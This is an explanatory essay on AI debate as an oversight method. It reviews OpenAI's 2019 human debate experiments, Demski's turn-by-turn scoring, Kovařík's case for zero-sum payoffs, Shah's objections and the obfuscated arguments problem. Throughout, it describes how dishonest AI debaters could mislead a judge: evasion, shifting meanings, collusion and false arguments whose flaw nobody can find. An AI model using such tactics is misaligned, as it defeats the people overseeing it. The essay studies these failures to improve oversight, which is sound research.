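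She then noticed that her proposal could also produce a biased judge. As the answers improve, the judge may get used to reporting high probabilities and stop examining the arguments. Her remedy uses four AI systems. Two write answers, and a coin toss that only those two can see makes one of them the proponent. The proponent receives the probability that the judge gives to its answer, and the other writer loses the same amount. The remaining two systems argue about the answers and receive the difference between the two probabilities. Since they cannot prove to the judge which answer came from the proponent, the judge has to look at the arguments.

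Christiano saw less of a conflict between the judge's honest opinion and his own rule. If debate works, the better answer wins at equilibrium, and a judge who knows this will honestly believe the winner. But this agreement follows from debate working, so it can't help show that debate works. None of these proposals came with an experiment, though Christiano referred Demski to the rules his team had been trying out on people.

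### The rules OpenAI tried in 2019

The team's first human debates had few rules. Barnes and colleagues describe how debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare these verdicts with the judges' guesses before reading anything, and with their answers after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers tended to rush, but the debates were still unreliable when the team brought in bright, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

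The team therefore stopped looking for small statistical improvements and aimed for more than 90 per cent correct verdicts within ten minutes. It also wanted participants to feel that a dishonest answer put them at a fundamental disadvantage. The researchers could see much more quickly whether a new rule met this standard than whether it slightly improved on a baseline. Later experiments also relied on judges' accuracy, usually comparing debate with consultancy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that accuracy is the wrong measure of a protocol if the aim is alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

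The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. The team wanted questions that debaters could answer confidently, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single argument could settle. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team dropped a question about slinkies because none of the debaters or experimenters could find a convincing explanation for what the toy springs did in videos.

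In the team's structured rules, a round starts with a claim and an objection to it. In the researchers' example, the dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. Both then support their positions at the same time, with two to four claims each. The supporting claims and the statement they support may total no more than 250 characters. Next, the debaters write objections to each other's arguments, again at the same time and within 250 characters. An objection may attack a single claim or the way the claims fit together.

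The debaters then concede or challenge each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument, and a challenged one can open a new round with its own supporting claims and objections. The depth limit, the number of further rounds allowed, falls by one with each new round. The team had not settled how to choose between several challenged objections, so it let the dishonest debater choose, which made the test harder. In the illustration, the dispute moves from the primes up to 20 to those up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims there are five and the honest one says four. It then moves to the primes between 5 and 10, where they say two and one, respectively.

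Once the rounds end, the judge can read them all for context but rules only on the last one, deciding whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection attached.

How the judge should treat an unchallenged claim depends on how the debate ended. If the depth limit had reached zero, the debaters could not have continued the dispute, and the judge is not instructed to infer anything from their silence. If rounds remained, the judge is to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted each conceded objection after a debate about it, and that no other claim is open to an obvious objection that they would probably have accepted. As in Christiano's reply to Demski, the judge can infer something from a debater's silence only if the debater could have responded.

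The judge is also told that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims. Clear evidence of a lie should therefore decide the debate, and the judge can take a claim to be true if both sides agree on it. Barnes and colleagues thought this much easier than weighing two whole cases. In actual training both debaters may lie, but they argued that this doesn't change which strategy is best, as long as complete honesty beats every kind of dishonesty more than half the time. Complete honesty may still be hard to learn, because if the judge reliably rewards nothing less, a debater that lies a little less than before may get no credit.

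Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that their instruction about concessions was wrong. Suppose the honest debater has a 90 per cent chance of winning when the opponent raises a false objection. If the honest debater challenges the objection, the chance of winning the next round is 80 per cent. If the honest debater concedes it, the chance of winning the current round falls to 85 per cent. So conceding is the better choice, even though the judge would have rejected the objection four times out of five. The opponent gains by raising any objection that has more than a 10 per cent chance of success. What the judge should infer from a concession therefore depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer. The team left this problem open.

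### Evasion and ambiguity

The researchers introduced this structure because dishonest debaters were so good at avoiding questions. In one free-form debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. In many debates, both sides kept repeating their most appealing points, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. An unanswered objection could mean that the debater had no answer or that the conversation had moved on.

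In an interview for the podcast AXRP, Barnes told Filan (2021) that she thought even a cleverer reader could not have judged the debate. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a listener who knows no physics cannot tell which accusation to pursue, however carefully they listen. The physicists do know, so the rules should make use of their knowledge. Under the structured rules, a debater who ignores an objection concedes it.

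However, recursion made another problem worse. When a dispute narrows to one short claim, the judge sees little of its context, and a dishonest debater can choose what the claim means after seeing which part of the argument is under attack. In another debate about floating ice, one debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but this does not imply that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement does not increase.

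The dishonest debater could therefore defend either step, by claiming to have meant the ice if the opponent disputed the increase, and the ice and the air if the opponent disputed the spill. No single reading made both claims true, but neither was refuted, so a judge who trusted every unrefuted claim would have reached a false conclusion. The honest debater could try to explain the trick, but the explanation took up space and was hard for the judge to follow. The judge couldn't simply penalise vague language either, because nobody can define every term in 250 characters and honest debaters are vague too.

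A debater can combine true and precise claims in a misleading way. An honest opponent then has no false claim to attack, and their silence looks like agreement with the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), on the next stage of the project, describes adding another question to every round, about which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. An honest debater who accepts every claim can contest this question instead, by explaining what is misleading about the combination.

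### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

The team's remedy for ambiguity was cross-examination. A debater picks an earlier statement by the opponent and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, as it was immediately after writing the statement, answers within the same limit. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it has no basis for choosing the more convenient meaning. The questioning takes place outside the main debate and uses none of the judge's time. The questioner can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge the most useful answer.

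In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask copies of its opponent whether "displacement" refers only to the ice. If they usually say yes, it attacks the step from the ice's displacement to the spilled water. If they usually say that the term includes the air, it replies that the air escapes rather than sinking lower. If they contradict each other, it shows the judge two conflicting answers. The team hoped that rephrasing the question would deal with copies that refuse to answer, and that the judge would otherwise notice the evasion. It acknowledged that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

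The debate about primes works the same way. The honest debater asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes the endpoints, and the copy answers that it includes 10 but not 5. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim that there are two is false. If the copy had included 5, the claim would have been true. But the dishonest debater needs five primes up to 10, and the other three would have to be 2, 3 and 5, so the argument would have counted 5 twice. The honest debater would then have attacked how the claims were combined.

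The method assumes that the honest debater can predict the copies' answers and so knows which claim to attack. This is plausible if both debaters are the same model and share its activations, the intermediate values the network computes. Cross-examination also lets the debaters find out in advance which claims they both accept. The judge then has better grounds for believing an undisputed claim, because the debater who made it has committed to one meaning.

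Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down, before the debate, every claim they might need. This was infeasible because nobody can foresee every line of attack. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacks later knowledge. In theory, this questioning extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

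It is less clear what cross-examination would do in training. A dishonest debater would benefit from answers that its copies can match and its opponent cannot predict, but the opponent is a copy too. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but cannot coordinate in secret. They thought the game might have no equilibrium, in which case the usual argument that training leads to honest debaters would not apply.

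As a substitute for copying human debaters, the team also considered, but had not yet tried, pairing each debater with a partner who waits outside the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers, and Alice's team wins if he correctly guesses which came from Bob's partner. A reader of the team's account noticed that a pair who expected to lose could demand this test at any point and have a 50% chance of winning by guessing blindly.

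The evidence for the structured rules is mostly the judgement of the people who designed them. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what they had been doing. To find tougher critics, the team invited outsiders to test the rules adversarially in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, and offered 30 dollars an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. Barnes and Christiano also report that they started screening judges. To qualify, judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would be careful readers but not experts.

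### After the sub-debate

Christiano told Demski that the team no longer let the last round decide the whole debate. After debating a subclaim, the debaters return to the original question and make new arguments, and one of them may now see that they should concede. A debater who made an untenable claim about the original question must eventually receive a penalty for it, on top of whatever they won or lost in the sub-debate. In the dispute about caffeine and learning, Alice might lose the argument over one excluded study, then return to the original question and show that including the study hardly changes her result. Demski later proposed different payoffs in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

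The team also changed how debaters choose what to dispute. Barnes and Christiano considered picking one debater at random to choose, but a dishonest debater could return to the same question every time, and the debate would never reach anything the judge could check. They therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points several times and regain them all by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and finds no flaw. If both are willing to give up points, one is picked at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends.

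The payments make silence easier to interpret, because it now means that neither debater expected to recover the payment by making a challenge. But debaters can expect this for different reasons. By the end of 2020, the team had found that people could build false arguments too large for either side to search. An honest debater who is sure that such an argument is wrong but cannot find the flaw has as little reason to pay for a challenge as one who believes the argument.

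## Arguments that stand until they are defeated

Few practical arguments depend on a claim as easy to check as 8 + 5 = 13. If a payroll program has paid everyone correctly for two years, a judge has good reason to trust it, but a single new fact may take that reason away. Philosophers call reasoning defeasible when it justifies a conclusion but further information can remove the justification without showing that any premise was false.

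Demski built a debate protocol on this idea in 2020. In his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he wanted to make a case for debate that would hold even if factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, fails. Every ruling in his protocol is provisional, so whether debaters do better by being honest depends on how exchanges of argument and reply end. Philosophers and computer scientists had studied how such exchanges end long before anyone proposed AI debate.

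### Two kinds of defeater

John Pollock points out in *Defeasible Reasoning* that much everyday reasoning is not deductively valid, although a long philosophical tradition held that good reasoning must be. In a deductively valid argument, nobody can reject the conclusion without rejecting a premise. But if a wall looks grey, it is reasonable to believe that it is grey, and someone who learns that the light is dim may have to give up this belief although the wall still looks grey. Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* distinguishes conclusive reasons, which logically entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which only create a presumption. For example, the fact that 8 and 5 make 13 is a conclusive reason to reject a claim that they make 16, while two years of correct payments are a prima facie reason to trust the payroll program.

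A defeater is an argument that, if it stands, removes the support for an earlier argument. Pollock describes two kinds. Suppose someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells them that some swans are not white. His statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to deny the conclusion. Next Simon, whom they know to be reliable, tells them that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's word is then no longer a good reason to believe anything about swans, though he may have been right by luck, and Simon has given no reason to think that all swans are white. Simon's statement is an undercutting defeater, which attacks the step from a reason to a conclusion. Because it defeats Herbert's testimony, the original conclusion stands again.

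Rebutting works in both directions, since the white swans also count against Herbert's claim, but undercutting does not, because nothing Herbert said about swans casts doubt on Simon. A debater can therefore undercut an answer without knowing the right one.

Philosophers still disagree about how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon argues that an undercutting defeater works only on someone who has beliefs about what their original belief is based on, whereas a rebutting defeater works by itself. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (Casullo 2016) rejects this. If Sturgeon is right, a judge who has forgotten why they accepted a claim may be unmoved when a debater undercuts the reason for it.

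### Working out which arguments stand

When arguments attack other arguments, it can be hard to see which ones a reasonable person should accept. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Phan Minh Dung (1995) found a way to calculate this using only which arguments attack which, ignoring their content. He called a set of arguments together with a list of these attacks an argumentation framework.

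A set *S* of arguments defends an argument if, for every attack on that argument, some member of *S* attacks the attacker. Dung writes *F*(*S*) for the set of arguments that *S* defends. The grounded extension, his most cautious answer to which arguments to accept, is the smallest set for which *F*(*S*) = *S*. When there are finitely many arguments, one can find it by starting with the empty set and applying *F* until nothing changes. The first step gives the arguments that nothing attacks, since these need no defence. The second adds the arguments that these unattacked arguments defend, and so on.

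In the payroll case, let *a* be the argument that the program is correct because it has worked for two years. Let *b* be the objection that a change to the overtime code has not been tested. This objection undercuts *a*. Let *c* be the reply that the change affected only a comment.

| Attacks | Calculation | Grounded extension | Result for *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* attacks *a* | *F*(∅) = {*b*}, *F*({*b*}) = {*b*} | {*b*} | *a* falls |
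| *b* attacks *a*, *c* attacks *b* | *F*(∅) = {*c*}, *F*({*c*}) = {*a*, *c*}, then no change | {*a*, *c*} | *a* stands |
| *b* attacks *a*, *b* and *c* attack each other | *F*(∅) = ∅ | empty | unsettled |
| *b* attacks *a*, *c* attacks *b*, *d* attacks *c*, and so on without end | *F*(∅) = ∅ | empty | unsettled |

The third row would fit a case where one colleague reports that the code has changed and another reports that it has not. Pollock calls this collective defeat. In his example, Jones comes into a windowless room and says that it is raining, then Smith comes in and says that it isn't. Anyone who thinks the two men equally reliable should form no belief about the weather. If Jones were much more reliable, it would make sense to believe him, but Dung's list of attacks does not record how strong each reason is. Pollock thought that an adequate theory had to take strength into account,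 though he gave up his own 1995 proposal for how to do it.

In the last row, every argument has an attacker, so the calculation stops at the first step without accepting any argument.

Dung also defined a bolder answer, the preferred extension. This is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and together defend every member, and that cannot be enlarged without losing either property. The third row has two such sets, {*b*} and {*a*, *c*}. The last row also has two, one with *a*, *c* and every second argument after that, and the other with the rest. A judge could accept either set without contradiction, but the pattern of attacks gives no reason to prefer one. Dung proved that if no chain of attacks goes on for ever, there is exactly one preferred extension, and it is the same as the grounded one. A circle of attacks counts as an endless chain, because one can go round it indefinitely.

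### Who gets the last word

Dung presents his theory as an account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." His example is an argument between two people from countries at war about whose government is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for not recognising his own. The second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. The first then calls the second's government a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins without anyone finding out whether the second had an answer.

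If each turn in a debate attacks only the turn before it, whoever speaks last wins. Nothing attacks the last argument, so it stands and defeats the one before it, which leaves the one before that standing, and so on back to the start. The opening argument therefore stands if an even number of replies follow it and falls if the number is odd. This is fair if the debaters have tried every reply, because the judge has then seen all the attacks that matter. If a time limit stopped them, the result may depend only on when. For example, if the replies could go on forever, the opening argument would fall if the debate stopped after seven replies and stand if it stopped after eight.

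Pollock distinguishes justified conclusions from warranted ones. A conclusion is justified if it survives all the reasoning someone has done so far. It is warranted if it would survive all the reasoning they could do from the information they already have. People would like their conclusions to be warranted, but to know that a conclusion is warranted, they must at least know that logic alone does not disprove it, and no mechanical procedure can confirm this in every case where it is true. A reasoner who insisted on certainty would therefore sometimes wait forever. In practice, people act on justified conclusions and expect to retract some of them.

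A judge in a debate has to do the same, but a change of mind after the verdict can't affect the payoffs. Even a finite chain of arguments may be too long to follow. One reader of Demski's essay imagined a ten-minute argument that takes twenty minutes to refute, followed by a defence of forty minutes and another objection of eighty. At that rate, six turns would last ten and a half hours. Each reply describes an exception to the one before, and each sounds convincing.

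This is why Demski had earlier dismissed the school-debate rule that unrefuted claims stand. A protocol that relies on replies needs a way to stop a debater from making a false reply and hoping that time runs out. His essay tries to do this through the payoffs.

### Bad proposals and bad objections

In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) defined a hellworld as a world of very low value by our own standards, and noted that it might look irresistible to anyone who didn't examine it closely. He thought it must be possible for such a world to be bad in a way nobody could describe to us. People can take in only a limited range of descriptions, and a powerful AI system might build a world whose faults lie outside that range. He then asked whether a trustworthy AI could always summarise what was wrong.

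Demski's first premise, a hopeful hypothesis he credits to Armstrong, is that if an option is bad, there is always a way to explain to a person why. The explanation is a defeater for the option. Demski finds the hypothesis reasonable, though not clearly true, because it is hard to say what it would mean for something to violate our values if no explanation could make us see it.

If the premise is true, people could safely choose the option that looks best, provided they had a reliable source of defeaters. Developers cannot create such a source by training a single AI system to argue against options, because the system would learn to produce clever objections to good and bad options alike, and the developers have no independent record of which objections are sound.

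The second premise, that defeaters have defeaters, deals with this. Demski means that if an objection is bad, there is an explanation of why it is bad. The same holds for a bad reply to a good objection, and so on at every level. Together, the premises imply that someone who knows the right thing to say can always answer a dishonest debater.

The first premise covers only the debater's ability to describe the flaw in simple enough terms. One commenter on the essay pointed out that, to be convinced, the judge must also see that the description applies to the argument in question. Another commenter worried about narrow questions. If someone asks how much a policy would improve a certain measure, an honest answer may leave out the harm the policy would do elsewhere, so debaters would need a reason to challenge the question itself.

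The premises also don't imply that every true answer wins. Demski's example is the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose he had fish but no evidence of it survives. "Fish" is then correct, but an opponent can still defeat it by pointing out that nobody has given a reason to believe it. Rohin Shah replied in the essay's comments that the honest answer is that nobody can know, perhaps with a guess based on what Greeks usually ate. Demski was content with a protocol that avoids mistakes, even if it can't establish some truths.

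In the 2018 theory, the judge's only weakness is a lack of time. Demski also had a different kind of judge in mind. His example is a person who checks routes for a travelling salesman and approves any route described with words such as "democratic" or "peaceful", forgetting to check the distance. This person can correct the mistake once somebody explains it. Further turns in the debate are meant to correct such errors, and Demski does not claim that they let the judge settle harder problems.

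### A score after every turn

In Demski's protocol, one debater opens with a proposal and the two take turns until neither has more to say or the debate stops at random. The judge rules on each new argument as if no reply will come. If the argument seems to defeat the previous one, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets nothing. The points add up over the whole debate.

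In Demski's example, a person finds a 100-dollar bill and asks what to do with it. The first debater, here called Alice, suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move soon and the next flat might not allow pets. He recommends taking a box of donuts to work every day until the money runs out, which will make everyone like the person. The judge is convinced, so Bob gains 1 point and Alice loses 2. Alice replies that the person's friend Sally would take the kitten, and the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge is convinced again, so Alice gains 1 point and Bob loses 2, and Bob concedes.

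Alice's reply restores her proposal in the same way that *c* restores *a* in Dung's framework. Both debaters finish with −1 point. Alice lost two points to Bob's objection and regained only one by answering it. Both would have done better if Bob had conceded at once, which would have given each of them zero.

To see why the penalty is 2, suppose that Bob has no honest objection but can think of a dishonest one that will convince the judge at first. It earns him 1 point. The debate then stops with probability *p*. If it goes on, Alice finds a convincing reply with probability *r*, and Bob loses 2 points. On average, the objection is worth

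1 − 2*r*(1 − *p*)

points to him, whereas conceding is worth zero. With a penalty of 1, the objection would be worth 1 − *r*(1 − *p*), which is never negative, because neither *r* nor 1 − *p* can be more than 1. Bob would then have nothing to lose by lying. Even if Alice always found the reply, his lie would be worth *p* on average, because the debate might stop before she could give it.

The table shows both values when the debate has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each turn.

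| Chance that the opponent finds a convincing reply | Value of an objection, penalty of 2 | Value of an objection, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 50 per cent | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 60 per cent | −0.08 | 0.46 |
| 90 per cent | −0.62 | 0.19 |
| 100 per cent | −0.80 | 0.10 |

With the larger penalty, lying stops being worthwhile once the opponent can answer about 56 per cent of lies. Random stopping also has to be fairly rare. If each debate had a 50 per cent chance of stopping after each turn, a lie would never have a negative value, however good the opponent was.

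If both debaters are honest and debates usually continue, neither gains by changing strategy, so honesty is an equilibrium. Demski thought that adding up points turn by turn helped to maintain this equilibrium. Under this scoring, a debater who has lied once can still avoid further losses by conceding, and faces the same incentives on the next turn as if they had not lied. If there is only a single verdict at the end, a losing debater has good reason to attack all of the opponent's arguments, even for a slim chance of winning.

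The score for each statement also depends only on the judge's reaction to it and to the next statement, so developers could train debaters to respond well to the current state of the argument without rewarding them for planning many turns ahead.

### Honest debaters can be deterred too

The same calculation applies when Bob is the honest one, because the judge gives points for convincing arguments whether or not they are honest. Suppose Alice has opened with a lie and Bob knows what is wrong with it. If he says so, he gains 1 point, but Alice may answer with another lie. Let *q* be the probability that she finds one that convinces the judge. Bob's objection is worth 1 − 2*q*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is 60 per cent, the objection is worth −0.08, so Bob does better to concede and let Alice's lie stand.

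A different penalty would not solve the problem. If the penalty is *L*, an objection is worth making only when the opponent's chance of answering it is less than 1 ÷ (*L*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is one in ten, doubling the penalty to 4 lowers this limit from about 56 per cent to about 28 per cent. This deters lies that Alice can answer only a third of the time, but it also deters Bob from raising a true objection when Alice has a one-in-three chance of answering it with a lie. For the scoring to work, the limit must fall between *q* and *r*, which is possible only if debaters can answer lies more reliably than they can explain away the truth.

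Demski reached a similar condition by a rougher argument. An honest debater should object to a lie only if the objection is at least twice as likely to succeed as the liar's answer to it, so training favours honesty only if lying is more than twice as hard as telling the truth. He saw that it was not enough for this to hold on average, because lies differ in difficulty. A general argument would require even the easiest lie to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. In the discussion with Shah, he agreed that the chance of a dishonest answer has to stay below 50 per cent in all cases and called this "a pretty high bar".

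Shah thought the scoring could work worse than an ordinary debate. If Alice opens with a lie and Bob is afraid to object, she is not penalized. When one debater's win is the other's loss, Bob has no reason to keep quiet, because conceding already means losing.

Another commenter doubted that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. Explaining why a misleading argument is wrong often takes longer than making it, and there may be more lies to choose from than truths. He imagined a person who knows only popular accounts of quantum mechanics and has a week to prepare for a mathematical test. Two superintelligent AI systems advise them, one trying to raise their score and the other trying to lower it, and the person doesn't know which is which. The commenter expected them to do badly, because a few well-chosen half-truths can ruin a beginner's understanding. He offered no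 experiment, but his example shows how *q* could be high even for debaters of equal ability.

### Kovařík's case for opposed payoffs

A few months earlier, in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020), Vojta Kovařík had described debate in much the same way, as a means of helping a person spot the flaws in an AI system's proposal. But he reached the opposite conclusion about payoffs, arguing that debate works only if it keeps the usual zero-sum payoffs, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

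In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent but also create a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. If confusion means a draw, the debater should speak up. If the organisers try to encourage clarity by penalising both sides for an inconclusive debate, the debater may do better to say nothing.

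Some assumed payoffs show how this could happen. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the debater has even chances if it doesn't mention the flaw, so staying silent is worth 0. If the debater points out the flaw, the judge is confused 10 per cent of the time. In the other 90 per cent, the debater wins 55 per cent of debates and loses 45 per cent, which contributes 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09. If confusion counts as a draw, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.09 more than staying silent. If confusion counts as a loss for both debaters, it subtracts 0.1, which makes pointing out the flaw worth −0.01, slightly less than staying silent.

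Kovařík concluded from this case that whenever payoffs are not fully opposed, the debaters share an interest in keeping their total reward high, which may conflict with exposing each other's mistakes. He advised designers to imagine that the debaters are greedy, extremely clever people and to be wary of any rule that would give them a conflict of interest.

Demski replied that the example concerned an extra penalty for confusion, which he was not proposing. But the general worry does apply to his payoffs. Every successful objection gives one debater 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so the pair loses a point, and their combined score is highest when nobody objects. If convincing false objections are always available, Demski wrote, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by hurting the other more. Unlike in that dilemma, a debater can leave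 at any time, and one who doesn't trust the opponent may be wise to leave early.

Early concessions also make it hard to tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, because the transcripts look alike. The second debater concedes at an honest equilibrium as soon as the first has given a good answer, but at a dishonest one it may concede because it expects to lose otherwise. In both cases, the debaters get little practice at exposing dishonest objections.

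One commenter raised the standard objection that such payoffs invite collusion. Demski answered that the commenter was treating training too much like a negotiation between people. If training rewards each statement only for its immediate effect, a debater that can gain a point by objecting will learn to object, even if this lowers the joint total. He accepted that a model might develop its own goals and collude to pursue them, but thought developers would need other methods to prevent this.

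He also saw a possible advantage in payoffs that let both sides be honest. If developers could look inside a neural network and detect when it was working out how to deceive the judge, they could penalise this wherever they found it in his protocol. In a zero-sum debate where the first speaker has already given the best answer, the second can win only by finding a plausible lie, so the same penalty might leave it with nothing to learn. Shah pointed out that this depends on the order of play, because both debaters can be honest in a zero-sum debate if they answer at the same time.

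### When every argument has a convincing reply

Shah's main objection applied to any scoring rule based on the judge's rulings. Demski assumed that every dishonest argument has an honest defeater, but not that honest arguments are safe from dishonest defeaters. In the worst case, every argument, true or false, has a reply that convinces the judge. The rulings then follow the same pattern whether the statements are true or false, so for any honest strategy, another strategy sometimes lies and earns just as much. Honesty may still be an equilibrium, but no such scoring rule can make it the only one.

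Shah suspected that in this situation either the first debater would say something and the second would concede, or they would keep replying to each other until time ran out and the last speaker won. The second outcome is the endless chain in Dung's framework. If every argument has an attacker, the grounded extension is empty, and the judge has no basis for preferring the honest side.

Honesty therefore needs chains of convincing replies to end, and to end at honest arguments. Shah distinguished three cases, all for an ordinary zero-sum debate:

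- If every chain ends before the debate does, the honest debater eventually makes an argument that has no convincing reply. Honesty always wins and is the only equilibrium.
- If no chain ever ends, lying leaves a debater with as many options as honesty does, and both can be equilibria.
- If most chains end quickly but some do not, honesty usually pays, and a debater can sometimes replace it with a dishonest strategy that does equally well.

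The first case requires more than Dung's theorem does. The theorem requires only that no chain of attacks is infinite, but a ten-turn debate needs every chain to have fewer than ten attacks. The debaters also have to find the replies, and the judge has to recognise them.

Whether a chain ends can depend on what the rules count as a reply. In an example that Demski gave Shah, Alice argues that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks her argument into steps. Bob disputes none of them. He says that 2 + 3 is 6 and 3 is one more than 2, so 2 + 2 must be one less than 6, which is 5. Alice asks him which of her steps is wrong. Bob says he doesn't know, since her argument may be enormous, and asks her which of his is wrong. In Pollock's terms, he has offered a rebutting defeater and refused to undercut anything. If Alice agrees to examine his argument, he can keep breaking it into further steps so that she never reaches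 the contradiction.

A rule that forces each debater to attack a specific step in the other's argument would prevent this. Each exchange would then move further down Alice's finite argument until the debate reached something the judge could check. Shah also suggested following both arguments in parallel, which would double the work. Both remedies bring back some of the decomposition that Demski had hoped to avoid.

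### What Demski conceded

Demski had preferred his payoffs because he thought they would stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. He reasoned that in a zero-sum debate, someone who has run out of honest arguments is certain to lose by conceding but has perhaps an even chance of getting the last word by continuing to argue. Shah answered that continuing helps only if the honest debater can't finish the argument because convincing dishonest replies never run out. In that case, he argued, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any payoffs.

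Demski accepted this and added a note to his essay, calling his analysis of the payoffs "pretty weird" and conceding that he has little argument for preferring them to zero-sum payoffs. In the comments he added that the penalty of 2 is useful only if lies are easy enough to find that a debater could go on lying for ever, yet hard enough to find that training still leads to honesty. He thought the situation would have to be strange for both to be true. He also granted that a zero-sum debate can have an honest equilibrium under his assumptions, but he considered it weak because a debater who is bound to lose does no worse by lying.

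Shah had argued that Demski's premises imply a version of factored cognition, in which every correct answer has a supporting argument that a person can check piece by piece. The Plato's lunch example counts against this if "correct" means true. Shah conceded that he had been using "correct" for answers whose supporting arguments eventually have no defeaters, and that the discussion had little to do with factored cognition.

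The two premises still stand after the exchange, with an addition from Shah. If there is always an explanation of why a bad argument is bad, some form of debate might protect judges from manipulation even on questions that nobody can split into checkable parts. But at least some good arguments must also lack convincing replies, or else the judge needs information from outside the debate to tell good arguments from bad ones. Demski was reluctant to assume that such good arguments exist. He thought it more cautious to suppose that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to anything.

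That left Demski with an argument about training. Even if dishonest replies always exist, honest ones may be easier to find, so debaters might learn honesty first. They might become so good at honest debate that any small step towards lying would lose, because their first lies would be clumsy. To win by lying, a debater would then have to learn to lie well in a single training step. Demski offered this as the best version of what he had been assuming and admitted that it would be hard to gain confidence in it. The exchange left him somewhat less convinced by debate than before.

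## False arguments that neither debater can refute

Demski assumed that a bad argument always has an explanation of why it is bad. Even if he was right, someone still has to find that explanation before the debate ends. In their 2019 experiments with human debaters, Barnes and colleagues found arguments that an honest debater knew were wrong but could not fault at any particular step.

One debate was about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she appealed to Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she couldn't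 find the mistake. The rules at the time treated an argument as correct if nobody could show a flaw in it.

She could have answered with the perpetual motion machine, which a judge might have found simpler and more convincing. But the judge would then have had to compare two large arguments, and the team had introduced recursion to avoid that.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a false argument is split into so many hard subclaims that neither debater can locate the flaw, even if both know that there is one. As far as they could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. Irving and others had warned years earlier that perfect play might need more computation than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create this situation in ordinary language.

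The evidence for this is informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a practised debater could produce them, but had not robustly shown this by experiment. The team also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### How to hide a flaw from oneself

A liar can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Suppose a coin is under a cup, and Alice wants to defend a false claim, *F*. She says that the coin shows heads, and that if it shows heads, *F* is true. In logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the coin shows heads, Alice's "if" claim is false, and if it shows tails, her claim about the coin is false. Exactly one of her two claims is false, but nobody can tell which without lifting the cup.

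Barnes and Christiano show how to repeat the trick with further uncertain claims. Each true claim splits into two true ones, and the false claim splits into one true and one false. After seven rounds, Alice has 128 claims, one of them false. Nobody would accept that a coin is relevant to icebergs, so in a real debate she needs subclaims that are relevant and sound like an honest debater's.

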